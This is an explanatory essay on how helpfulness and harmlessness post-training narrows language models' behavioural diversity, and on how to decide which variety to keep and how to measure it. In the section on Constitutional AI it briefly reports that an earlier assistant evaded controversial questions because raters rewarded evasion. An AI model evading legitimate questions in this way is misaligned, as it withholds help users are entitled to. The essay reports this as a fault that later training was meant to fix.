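# How helpfulness and harmlessness training changes the range of a language model's behaviour

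## What helpfulness and harmlessness training does to a pretrained model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. A base model can continue almost any kind of writing but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, give useful answers and avoid doing harm. This second phase is called *post-training*, and it makes the model a better assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the replies of InstructGPT, a post-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to those of GPT-3 itself about 85% of the time.

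Post-training usually also makes a model's replies more alike. A model's *behavioural diversity* is the range of content, tones, characters and views that it shows or can show on request. *Narrowing* is any loss of that range between the base model and the assistant. Developers intend some narrowing, such as the loss of abusive replies, but not all of it. For example, a model may end all its stories the same way, though no safety rule requires this.

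### A predictor with many voices

In pretraining, the model is given the start of a document, such as a novel, a news report, computer code or a forum argument, and has to predict what comes next. The next line of a forum thread depends on who is posting, what they want and how they write, so predicting it well requires some model of the writer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, illustrate this with an office story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. A woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The researchers call the characters that a model can simulate *personas*, and credit the idea to Andreas, Shanahan and others.

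Pretraining doesn't single out one of these voices as the right one. For example, one of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A base model given this prompt may write the story, or it may treat the prompt as the first exercise on a school worksheet and add a second. Both are plausible continuations of a web page that contains the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following an instruction helpfully and safely.

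Careful prompting can partly make a base model behave like a helpful assistant. Developers can place the request in a transcript after several conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Marks and colleagues describe an early case that used fourteen such conversations. A helpful reply is then the most likely continuation, so the base model produces one. Post-training makes the model behave this way by default, without the transcript.

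### One prompt through the training steps

The classic method begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), training on example prompts with written model answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write such answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For the bear prompt, a contractor writes a story, and training raises the probability of each word of that story given the prompt and the words before it. This makes the worksheet continuation unlikely. The model also learns the contractors' own style of storytelling.

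Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So in the next step the fine-tuned model writes several bear stories and a contractor ranks them. These judgements, on about 33,000 prompts, train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

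P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score. Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new bear stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring stories more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. The whole process, from human comparisons to reward model to reinforcement learning, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

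With the score as its only target, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual remedy is a *KL penalty*, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over replies the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how heavily this difference is penalized, so a small β allows strong optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward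 answers. Because the starting model is normally the SFT model, the penalty can preserve only the variety that remains after SFT.

The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), reaches the same objective by a shorter road. The best solution to the formula above has an exact form:

trained probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the score of a reply as β times the logarithm of trained over starting probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When two bear stories answer the same prompt, that extra term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises

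−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

In this loss, w is the preferred story, l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score gap into a probability. Each update raises the probability of the preferred story relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or new replies from the model during training.

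### Anthropic's experiment of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did much to popularise the phrase "helpful and harmless". The team at Anthropic collected separate data for the two goals, about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the helpfulness sessions, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The reply they rejected was then treated as the better one.

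Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that diverse judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so "helpful" in practice meant what a few dozen people at most tended to choose. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on the better reply only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledged that InstructGPT was fitted to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values in general.

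The Anthropic procedure used context distillation instead of written demonstrations. This technique trains a model to behave as though a set of exemplary conversations always preceded the user's request. The procedure then applied PPO with a KL weight of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered a reply's reward by less than 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point advantage raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary, and it can hardly have done much to preserve variety.

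They also noticed what happened to the variety, and described it in terms of *entropy*, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose that a model has just two endings for the bear story: the bear goes home alone, or the seal comes too. The entropy is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p and q are the probabilities of the two endings. If each has a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. At 90% and 10% it falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% to 0.08. When one ending is certain it is zero. The formula takes no account of quality. Entropy falls in the same way whether training has removed a bad ending or a perfectly good one.

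Bai and colleagues wrote that RLHF "tends to decrease the policy's entropy", where the policy is the language model being trained. This affected their data collection. For about five weeks, they retrained their models roughly weekly and used the newest ones to gather fresh comparisons, but a model with low entropy gives crowdworkers pairs of very similar replies. To increase variety, they deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in a training run and from different rounds of retraining, which they regarded as a partial fix. The lower entropy also interfered with rigidly formatted tests, since a post-trained model may give every permitted answer a very small probability.

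"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also considers whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on a subset of what it could already do. The paper offers some evidence but does not settle the question. Through much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This resembles the effect of a much simpler procedure, drawing many replies from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring ones, which discards most of the replies and adds no new skills.

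Work on the internals of later models also suggests that the other voices remain. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open post-trained models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The main direction of variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant sat close to the consultants. They could compare a post-trained model with its base model in only one case, Gemma 2 27B, and the two models' directions were nearly identical. However, the base model was reading text written by the post-trained model, which weakens the comparison. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there. If so, a model's narrow default behaviour is a poor guide to what it can do when a user asks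 for another character.

### Written principles and checkable answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with the judgements of a model that applied about ten written principles. The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, this assistant recommends an app when asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The developers ask it to criticise its reply against a principle, and it notes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrites the reply to fix these problems. The developers can repeat this several times with different principles. They use SFT to train a pretrained model on the final revisions, and the resulting model writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts. A model picks the better reply in each pair according to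 a principle. The developers train the reward model for reinforcement learning on these choices and the human helpfulness data.

The earlier assistant often evaded controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The new one was partly motivated by this fault, and was meant to engage with such questions and explain its objections. Outsiders can also read the principles, whereas they can learn little about what a model is being trained to do from tens of thousands of crowdworkers' choices. But when one model applies a short list of principles, it applies a single point of view very consistently.

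The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes how the use of AI judges has since spread well beyond this method. They cost less than human raters, who often disagree with one another on difficult tasks.

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing a calculation with the known result or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such answers, often called RLVR (for "verifiable rewards"), has become the dominant way to post-train models for reasoning, according to *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on generating research plans. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each reply against others to the same prompt. If a model answers 347 × 28 four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The simplest version subtracts this average from each reward. The correct answer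 scores +0.75, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one scores −0.25, which makes it less likely. If all four are right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Reaching the correct result by a different method earns no extra reward.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine these steps in different orders. The most open example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the team released the data and the intermediate models. The flagship models, called Think, write out their reasoning before they answer. They are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

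People rarely write or compare answers in this sequence. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers coming from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For each of 200,000 DPO prompts, a large model, Qwen 3 32B, supplied the preferred reply, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the rejected one. Nobody judged the individual pairs; the stronger model's reply was assumed to be better. Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the mathematics, the code and the explicit instructions. A request like the bear story has no correct answer, so a model scored the reply between 0 and 1. This stage had no KL penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it allowed larger changes to the model without destabilising training.

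Developers no longer treat harmlessness as a separate half of training. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, prompts from three safety collections make up about 4% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. The model also learns mathematics, code, format and tone at this stage, so we cannot simply attribute a current assistant's narrower range of behaviour to safety training.

The Olmo 3 family has two other lines that help to separate the possible causes of lost variety. Instruct answers directly, without written reasoning, and RL-Zero is trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 models from the family in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and found that the lines lose variety at different stages.

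Other recent projects depart from this order. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss-led project that applies DPO after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then trains the smaller version further to align it with a published charter. Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then training in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's own attempts word by word, then reinforcement learning. The Meta team went through each SFT dataset only about once, partly "to maintain entropy". So at least one large developer now tries to limit the loss of variety during training.

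Base models have changed too. Olmo 3's developers added instruction data and worked reasoning late in pretraining. Muse Glimmer's base model was trained for most of its pretraining to match the predictions of a larger Meta model. In 2026, base models are seldom trained only on raw web text, so comparing a base model with its assistant version can miss narrowing that happened during pretraining.

### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and across models

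"Less varied" can mean several things. One is that a model's replies to the same prompt become more alike, as in the entropy example above. If someone sent the bear prompt to one model sixteen times, for instance, the seal might have the same name in every story.

A model can also become uniform across prompts. The bear story, a cover letter and a funeral speech should read very differently, but the model may write all three in the same cheerful register with the same uplifting close. The two kinds of loss need not occur together. A model that gives one fixed reply to each prompt has no variety within prompts, but its replies to different prompts may still vary widely. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found RLHF reduced both kinds of variety.

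Finally, models from different developers can resemble one another, which Karouzos and colleagues also report from earlier research. Detecting this resemblance requires comparing several models. Where it exists, a user who is tired of one assistant's usual answers gains little by switching to a competitor. The resemblance could arise when developers train their models on answers from the same model, since each may pick up that model's habits.

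The distinction also matters for remedies. Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, so the crowdworkers saw a wider range of replies, but the range of each snapshot remained as narrow as before.

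## Deciding which variation to keep

Entropy doesn't measure quality, so a measurement of variety means little until the developer decides which variation to keep. If a model gives six different answers to 347 × 28, at least five are wrong, but six different stories about a bear may all be worth keeping.

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in a stated context, and wants developers, users and affected communities to name the differences that matter to them. For a general-purpose assistant, a practical way to begin is to collect example requests and sort them into four groups.

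| Decision about the variation | Example requests | What the developer wants | Sign that training went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | A multiplication; a polite question that a base model might answer with abuse | A correct and civil answer every time | Errors or insults still appear |
| Keep it by default | A bear story; names for a café | Different good replies for different people | Every story has the same ending |
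| Keep it available on request | A harsh review of a business plan; the case for one side of a political dispute | A tactful or balanced reply, unless the user asks for something else | The review stays gentle after the user asks for harshness |
| Leave it to the user | A dinner recipe; the tone of a letter | Whatever suits this person | Everyone gets the same recipe |

A behaviour is "available on request" if the developer prefers a different default, and "left to the user" if the developer has no preference. A developer may prefer tactful reviews, because many people take harsh ones badly, and still let users ask for harshness. The developer has no similar reason to favour beef over lentils. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products when it knows nothing about the user, but should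 switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Some products also have settings for such choices. ChatGPT users, for example, can pick a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

Context can move a request from one group to another. "The moon landings were faked" is a false answer to a history question, but it's a plausible line for a character in a novel. The developer therefore needs to sort whole requests rather than topics or sentences.

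### Intended and unintended narrowing

Narrowing is *intended* when the developer has decided to remove the variation that is lost, and *unintended* otherwise. The same training can cause both. Dierking and colleagues say that post-training is meant to make desirable replies reliable and undesirable ones rare, but that it can also make legitimate alternatives less likely. Rios-Sialer similarly describes laboratories that push a model towards behaviour they consider safe and, often without knowing it, make other parts of its behaviour more uniform.

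A single request can involve both kinds. A developer may want a model to review business plans gently by default, but not to lose the ability to write a harsh review when a user asks for one. Dierking and colleagues call concentration on one perspective in ordinary use *default collapse*, and the ability to adopt a stated perspective when told to *steerability*. A model can have a narrow default and still be fully steerable, although in their experiments one-sided training both narrowed the default and reduced steerability.

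It helps to list which variation to keep before looking at any results. Afterwards, a developer can claim that almost any loss was intended. If all the model's stories end happily, for example, the developer can say that the model was supposed to be positive.

Some narrow defaults may also predate post-training. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the model by default wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Probably no developer asked for that. But without stories from the base model, we can't tell whether post-training created the pattern, strengthened it or left it as it was. Rios-Sialer thinks such uniformity arises mainly because generative models amplify whatever is most common in their training data.

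### Three ways to represent disagreement

For contested questions, "keep the variety" is too vague an instruction. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate three things it could mean. They begin with the idea of a *reasonable* answer, one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that a significant part of the population would accept. Developers may rule out some answers for other reasons, such as safety. The set of all reasonable answers to a question x is its *Overton window*, W(x), a name borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The three forms of pluralism are then:

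- **Overton pluralism:** the model's reply covers every answer in W(x).
- **Steerable pluralism:** given the question and a perspective a, such as a culture or a school of thought, the model gives a reply that faithfully reflects a.
- **Distributional pluralism:** for a chosen population G, the model gives each answer y as often as the members of G do.

In an imaginary country, when asked "Should voting be compulsory?", 54% of people say no, 34% say yes, 10% are undecided, and 2% want to strip non-voters of their citizenship.

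An Overton-pluralistic model would briefly summarize the debate. Compulsory voting brings in people who would otherwise stay at home, so governments have to pay attention to them, but it also punishes people for a choice that many consider part of political freedom. The reply might add a compromise, such as requiring people to attend but letting them leave the ballot blank.

A steerably pluralistic model would answer from the perspective the user specified. For example, it would argue as a libertarian that the state has no right to force anyone to vote, or as someone worried about inequality that people have a duty to vote.

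If a hundred people each asked a distributionally pluralistic model for a short answer, about 54 would get "no" and about 34 would get "yes". About ten would hear that it was undecided, and two would get the proposal about citizenship. This is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for real respondents, but much less useful to a voter who wants to think the question through, since chance decides which side the voter hears.

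Overton and distributional pluralism conflict here, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be unable to satisfy both. The Overton model gives all hundred people much the same survey of the debate. A test that compares repeated replies to one prompt would measure almost no variety, although each reply contains several views. The distributional model would score well on that test while showing each person only one view.

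Overton and distributional models also treat rare opinions differently. If the developer counts the citizenship proposal as reasonable, an Overton reply may present it alongside a view that 27 times as many people hold, which creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, so that the reader learns the distribution without the model sampling from it. A distributional model gets the proportions right but repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. The developer can exclude those opinions, but then the model no longer matches the population exactly.

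Steerability conflicts less with the others, because it applies after a user has named a perspective. If a user asks for a libertarian argument, a model that keeps inserting the opposing case represents that perspective poorly, so an explicit request has to take priority over the balanced default. The developer must still decide which perspectives to allow. The model may also caricature libertarians by attributing the same views to all of them, when they disagree among themselves.

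Each form also depends on a decision that the definitions leave open, such as who judges what is reasonable or which population a model with users worldwide should match. None of the forms fits the bear story very well, because nobody has surveyed how often people would give the seal a name, and no single reply could contain every reasonable story.

It is unclear how close ordinary training already comes to Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports the view that the two are compatible because longer replies typically include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues expect some pluralism where users like it, but they point to evidence that people prefer assertive answers, so training on their preferences would reward a model for picking a side.

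### Arguments for and against a uniform default

Some uniformity makes an assistant dependable. If two passengers ask an airline's chatbot whether they can return the same kind of ticket, they should get the same answer. Even Sorensen and colleagues, who want more pluralism, name customer support as a setting where matching the range of human answers may be undesirable. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when the model lacks context, provided that users can override it. A predictable default is also easier to test before release. These reasons support uniform facts and rules, but they don't explain why everyone who asks for a story about a bear should get one where it meets the same seal.

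Another defence of post-training is that much of the lost variety was worthless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that random text is maximally diverse but useless. They propose counting only the variety among replies that are good enough. Suppose a base model writes ten different stories, three of them readable, and an assistant writes ten readable stories with five distinct plots. The base model's stories vary more overall, but the assistant gives the reader five distinct readable stories to choose from instead of three.

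This seems right, but much depends on who sets the standard. Almost everyone would agree that a program that crashes has failed. A story that breaks the usual rules may be bad or original, and a judge with conventional taste will tend to reject it either way. Rios-Sialer warns that without a careful account of which differences matter, people discard productive variation as error. The quality argument is therefore stronger for code than for fiction, and weakest for moral and political views, where people disagree about what a good answer is.

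The main worry about uniformity is that an assistant that gives very many people the same framing of a question could make their views more alike, even if each reply is sensible. One columnist with predictable opinions does little harm, because readers have others to turn to. Rios-Sialer argues that too little diversity in models' output would, over time, reduce people's ability to interpret their own experience and imagine alternatives, through many losses that each look small. Sorensen and colleagues add that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake.

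Rios-Sialer supports the long-run prediction with argument rather than measurement. There is some evidence on a smaller scale. For example, Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment in which essays written with help from an RLHF-trained model were more alike than essays written with help from a base model. But similarity between essays does not necessarily mean similarity between beliefs. The worry also applies to balanced answers. If millions of people read the same survey of the debate on compulsory voting, they all see several views, but the selection and framing are the same for everyone.

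A developer who settles on a single default must also decide whom it should please. Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF aims at an average preference and so treats disagreement between people as noise. They describe an alternative in which the developer models a jury of raters separately and chooses openly how to combine their scores:

w = ( (1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the score from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much unequal scores count against a reply. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 the geometric mean is used instead. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest juror's score.

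Suppose three jurors score a one-sided reply 9, 9 and 2, and a balanced reply 6, 6 and 6. The one-sided reply has the higher average (6.7 to 6), but the balanced reply has the higher geometric mean (6 to about 5.5) and the higher minimum (6 to 2). The jurors' scores are the same in each case, so the winner depends on the developer's choice of α. The method assumes that one juror's 6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful, and that the developer has picked a suitable jury. But outsiders can at least see the choice and argue with it.

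### The published aims of Anthropic and OpenAI

Two large developers have published accounts of how they want their models to behave, which help show what narrowing they intend. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for even-handedness on contested questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so rather than present a false balance. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this is roughly an Overton default with steerability on request.

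OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 revision, which reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's approach to contested topics goes back at least to the February 2025 version. The company wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

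The Model Spec also ranks its instructions in levels that resemble the four groups. No user or developer can override the root-level rules, so they suit variation that the model's developer wants to remove. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines are weaker still, and context alone can override them, as when a user's writing style suggests a casual reply.

The two companies differ more on tone. Anthropic describes a character for Claude, with traits such as curiosity, warmth and directness. Claude may change its voice or play a persona, but its underlying values and personality should stay the same, as an actor's do. OpenAI has moved towards prescribing less. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October revision dropped most of the Spec's style rules. Mowshowitz notes that the revision also dropped sections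 on being curious and loving humanity, and objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

This difference affects which behaviour counts as unintended. If Claude seems equally curious in a cover letter and a funeral speech, Anthropic may regard that as the character it wanted, but probably not if both end with the same uplifting sentence. If a GPT model has a fixed manner, fewer of OpenAI's published rules now call for it. But removing a rule from a document doesn't retrain a model, so the old manner may persist.

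Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to protect users' independence of thought. Anthropic asks Claude to support people's own reasoning, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could influence society far more than one person doing the same. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI puts more weight on users' decisions. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. If a user asks for an angry email, the model can mention that the user may regret sending it, but shouldn't treat its guess about the user's later feelings as the user's decision. By that standard, a model that quietly softens the email removes variation that should be the user's choice.

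A model may not meet the aims stated in such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how to measure whether models conform to their developers' specifications. For variety, that means turning each aim into test requests, such as a neutral question about compulsory voting and requests for the best case on each side.

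## Measuring how varied a model's replies are

Measuring variety requires many replies to the same prompt. Researchers usually choose prompts with many good answers, sample sixteen or more replies to each, keep the sampling settings fixed, repeat the process with the base model, and score quality separately from variety. A careless choice at any of these steps can create an apparent loss of variety or hide a real one.

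### Collecting the replies

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two sets of prompts. The researchers wrote 100 prompts themselves, including requests for something random ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative tasks and matters of taste. Another 1,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most WildChat requests don't allow several good answers, so the team used a language model to select those that do. Its choices agreed with the researchers' own labels 85% of the time. The team also limited the influence of a few heavy users, who would otherwise have skewed the set towards topics such as anime.

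Each reply should come from a new conversation. When Zhang and colleagues left each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of human writers. That method doesn't measure how much replies vary when different people each ask once.

A model also looks more varied when more of its replies are sampled. An ending that it writes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten stories, 56% in sixteen and 92% in fifty. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of replies from each model. Karouzos and colleagues took sixteen replies per prompt, with about 500 prompts in most of their 15 tasks. Sixteen replies to one prompt give only a rough estimate, but the average over hundreds of prompts is much steadier.

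Two settings change a model's word probabilities before it picks each word. *Temperature* raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely words, up to a total probability of p, and drops the rest. Anyone who compares a base model at temperature 1 with an assistant at 0.6 may mistake a difference in settings for an effect of training.

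Using the same settings for both models also has a drawback, because their developers may recommend different ones. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended values for the base model were 1.0 and 0.7. They found that the shared settings lowered the base model's variety by 3% to 18% on average, depending on the measure. This was far less than the gap between the base model and the finished assistants.

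The same change of settings can also affect two models unequally. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) varied temperature and top-p on science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The worst settings cut the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B by 19%, and that of its assistant version by 3%. For a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, the losses were 31% for the base model and 20% for the assistant. They suggest that an assistant has fewer plausible words to choose from, so changing the settings has less effect. Reporting variety at two or three temperatures is therefore safer than reporting it at one.

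Base models also need special prompting, because without it they may not do what was requested. If a request for bear stories produced sixteen different school worksheets, the replies would still look varied. Shypula and colleagues found a similar problem with programs, where a base model scored highest on a measure that ignores quality, although very few of its programs ran. Putting sample conversations before the request helps, but the base model may then imitate them. The assistant normally receives the request in its own chat format, and Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which that format itself reduced variety. Running the assistant on the base model's prompt as well helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

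### The effective number of answers

Suppose that a reader sorts sixteen bear stories from each model by how they end, and then marks which stories are good enough to keep. These counts are invented:

| Ending | Base model, all | Base model, acceptable | Assistant, all acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bear goes home alone | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The seal comes home with the bear | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| They agree to meet every summer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
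| A storm separates them | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The seal was a dream | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| **Effective number** | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The base model produced five endings, but one of them appeared only once. The *effective number of answers* allows for this. It is the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. Five equally common endings would give 5. The base model's shares (6/16, 4/16 and so on) have an entropy of 1.46, and exp(1.46) is 4.3. The assistant's shares have an entropy of 0.38, which gives 1.5. This formula uses natural logarithms. If entropy is measured in bits, raising 2 to that power gives the same answer.

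The effective number fell by 2.8 between the base model and the assistant. But the reader rejected nine of the base model's stories, some because they contradicted themselves and others because a page of school exercises followed the ending. The seven acceptable stories have an effective number of 3.6, which is the base model's *quality-filtered diversity*. By this measure, discarding bad stories accounts for 0.7 of the drop, and the other 2.1, about three quarters of the total, is a loss of variety among good stories.

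The split is less certain than it looks, because seven stories tend to have a lower effective number than sixteen. Seven stories drawn at random from the base model's sixteen, good and bad alike, would have an effective number of about 3.5 on average. The smaller sample alone could explain the fall from 4.3 to 3.6, and real narrowing could account for nearly all of the overall drop. A careful evaluator would keep sampling until both models had sixteen acceptable stories.

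Shypula and colleagues had this problem with programs and switched to comparing pairs. In the example, 95 of the 120 possible pairs of base-model stories have different endings, or 79%. Among the seven acceptable stories, 17 of 21 pairs differ, or 81%, so filtering removes no variety by this measure. For the assistant, 28 of 120 pairs differ, or 23%.

They also build quality into the score itself. For prose, each pair of replies a and b receives

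V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

where V is a quality score from 0 to 1 and Sim is the similarity of the two replies, also from 0 to 1. The model's score is the average over all pairs, including those that contain a bad reply. If V is 1 for an acceptable story and 0 for a bad one, and Sim is 1 for stories with the same ending and 0 otherwise, the base model now scores 17/120, or 14%. The assistant still scores 23%, so it comes out ahead.

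The two calculations suit different purposes. Good stories from the base model differ more from one another than the assistant's do, which matters to a developer who wants to know what training did. Two requests to the assistant are more likely to produce two good stories with different endings, which matters to someone who will read only two. A user who reads all sixteen stories from each model still finds four different endings among the base model's good stories and two among the assistant's. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models can offer more useful variety, but this result depends on counting per attempt.

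Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks that a program can check. They measured variety among all sixteen replies, then among only the correct ones, and treated the loss of variety that remained among correct replies as real narrowing. Real narrowing's share of the total loss ranged from under 10% on a programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. The method needs at least two correct replies to a prompt, so it excludes prompts that a model nearly always gets wrong. A weak base model's average may therefore come from easier prompts than the assistant's, unless the evaluator keeps only the prompts for which both models gave at least two correct replies.

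Averages over mixed prompts can mislead even more. Suppose half the prompts in a test ask for arithmetic and half ask for stories. A base model has an effective number of 3 for arithmetic, because it makes mistakes, and 5 for stories, so its average is 4. One assistant scores 1 and 5, and another scores 3 and 3. Both average 3, but the first has stopped making arithmetic mistakes and its stories are as varied as before, while the second still makes mistakes and its stories are less varied. The evaluator should report results for each kind of request separately, using the groups that the developer chose beforehand.

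### When two answers count as one

The table depends on a reader being able to sort the stories. Researchers running a large test have to automate the sorting, and must first decide what counts as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues treat two replies as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names then count as the same. That seems right for a parent looking for a new bedtime story, but it would be wrong for someone who wants names for a seal.

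They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to the appendix. To sort a new reply, the program compares it with one random member of each existing group. It puts the reply in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. One mistaken comparison can therefore create a spurious group or merge a real one into another, and the result can depend on the order of the replies.

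*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds a second classifier for mathematical solutions, which the original doesn't cover. It also gives a prompt that has a language model judge whether a second reply would give the reader substantially new information. The prompt is easier to adapt to a new task than a classifier, but the judge may have blind spots of its own, so it is worth checking a few hundred of its decisions by hand.

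The benchmark's main score, *distinct_k*, is the number of groups among k replies. It is simple, but it doesn't measure how common each group is. The assistant in the table scores 2, and would still score 2 if eight of its stories had fallen in each group.

A second score combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who looks at one reply and then, with probability p, asks for another:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

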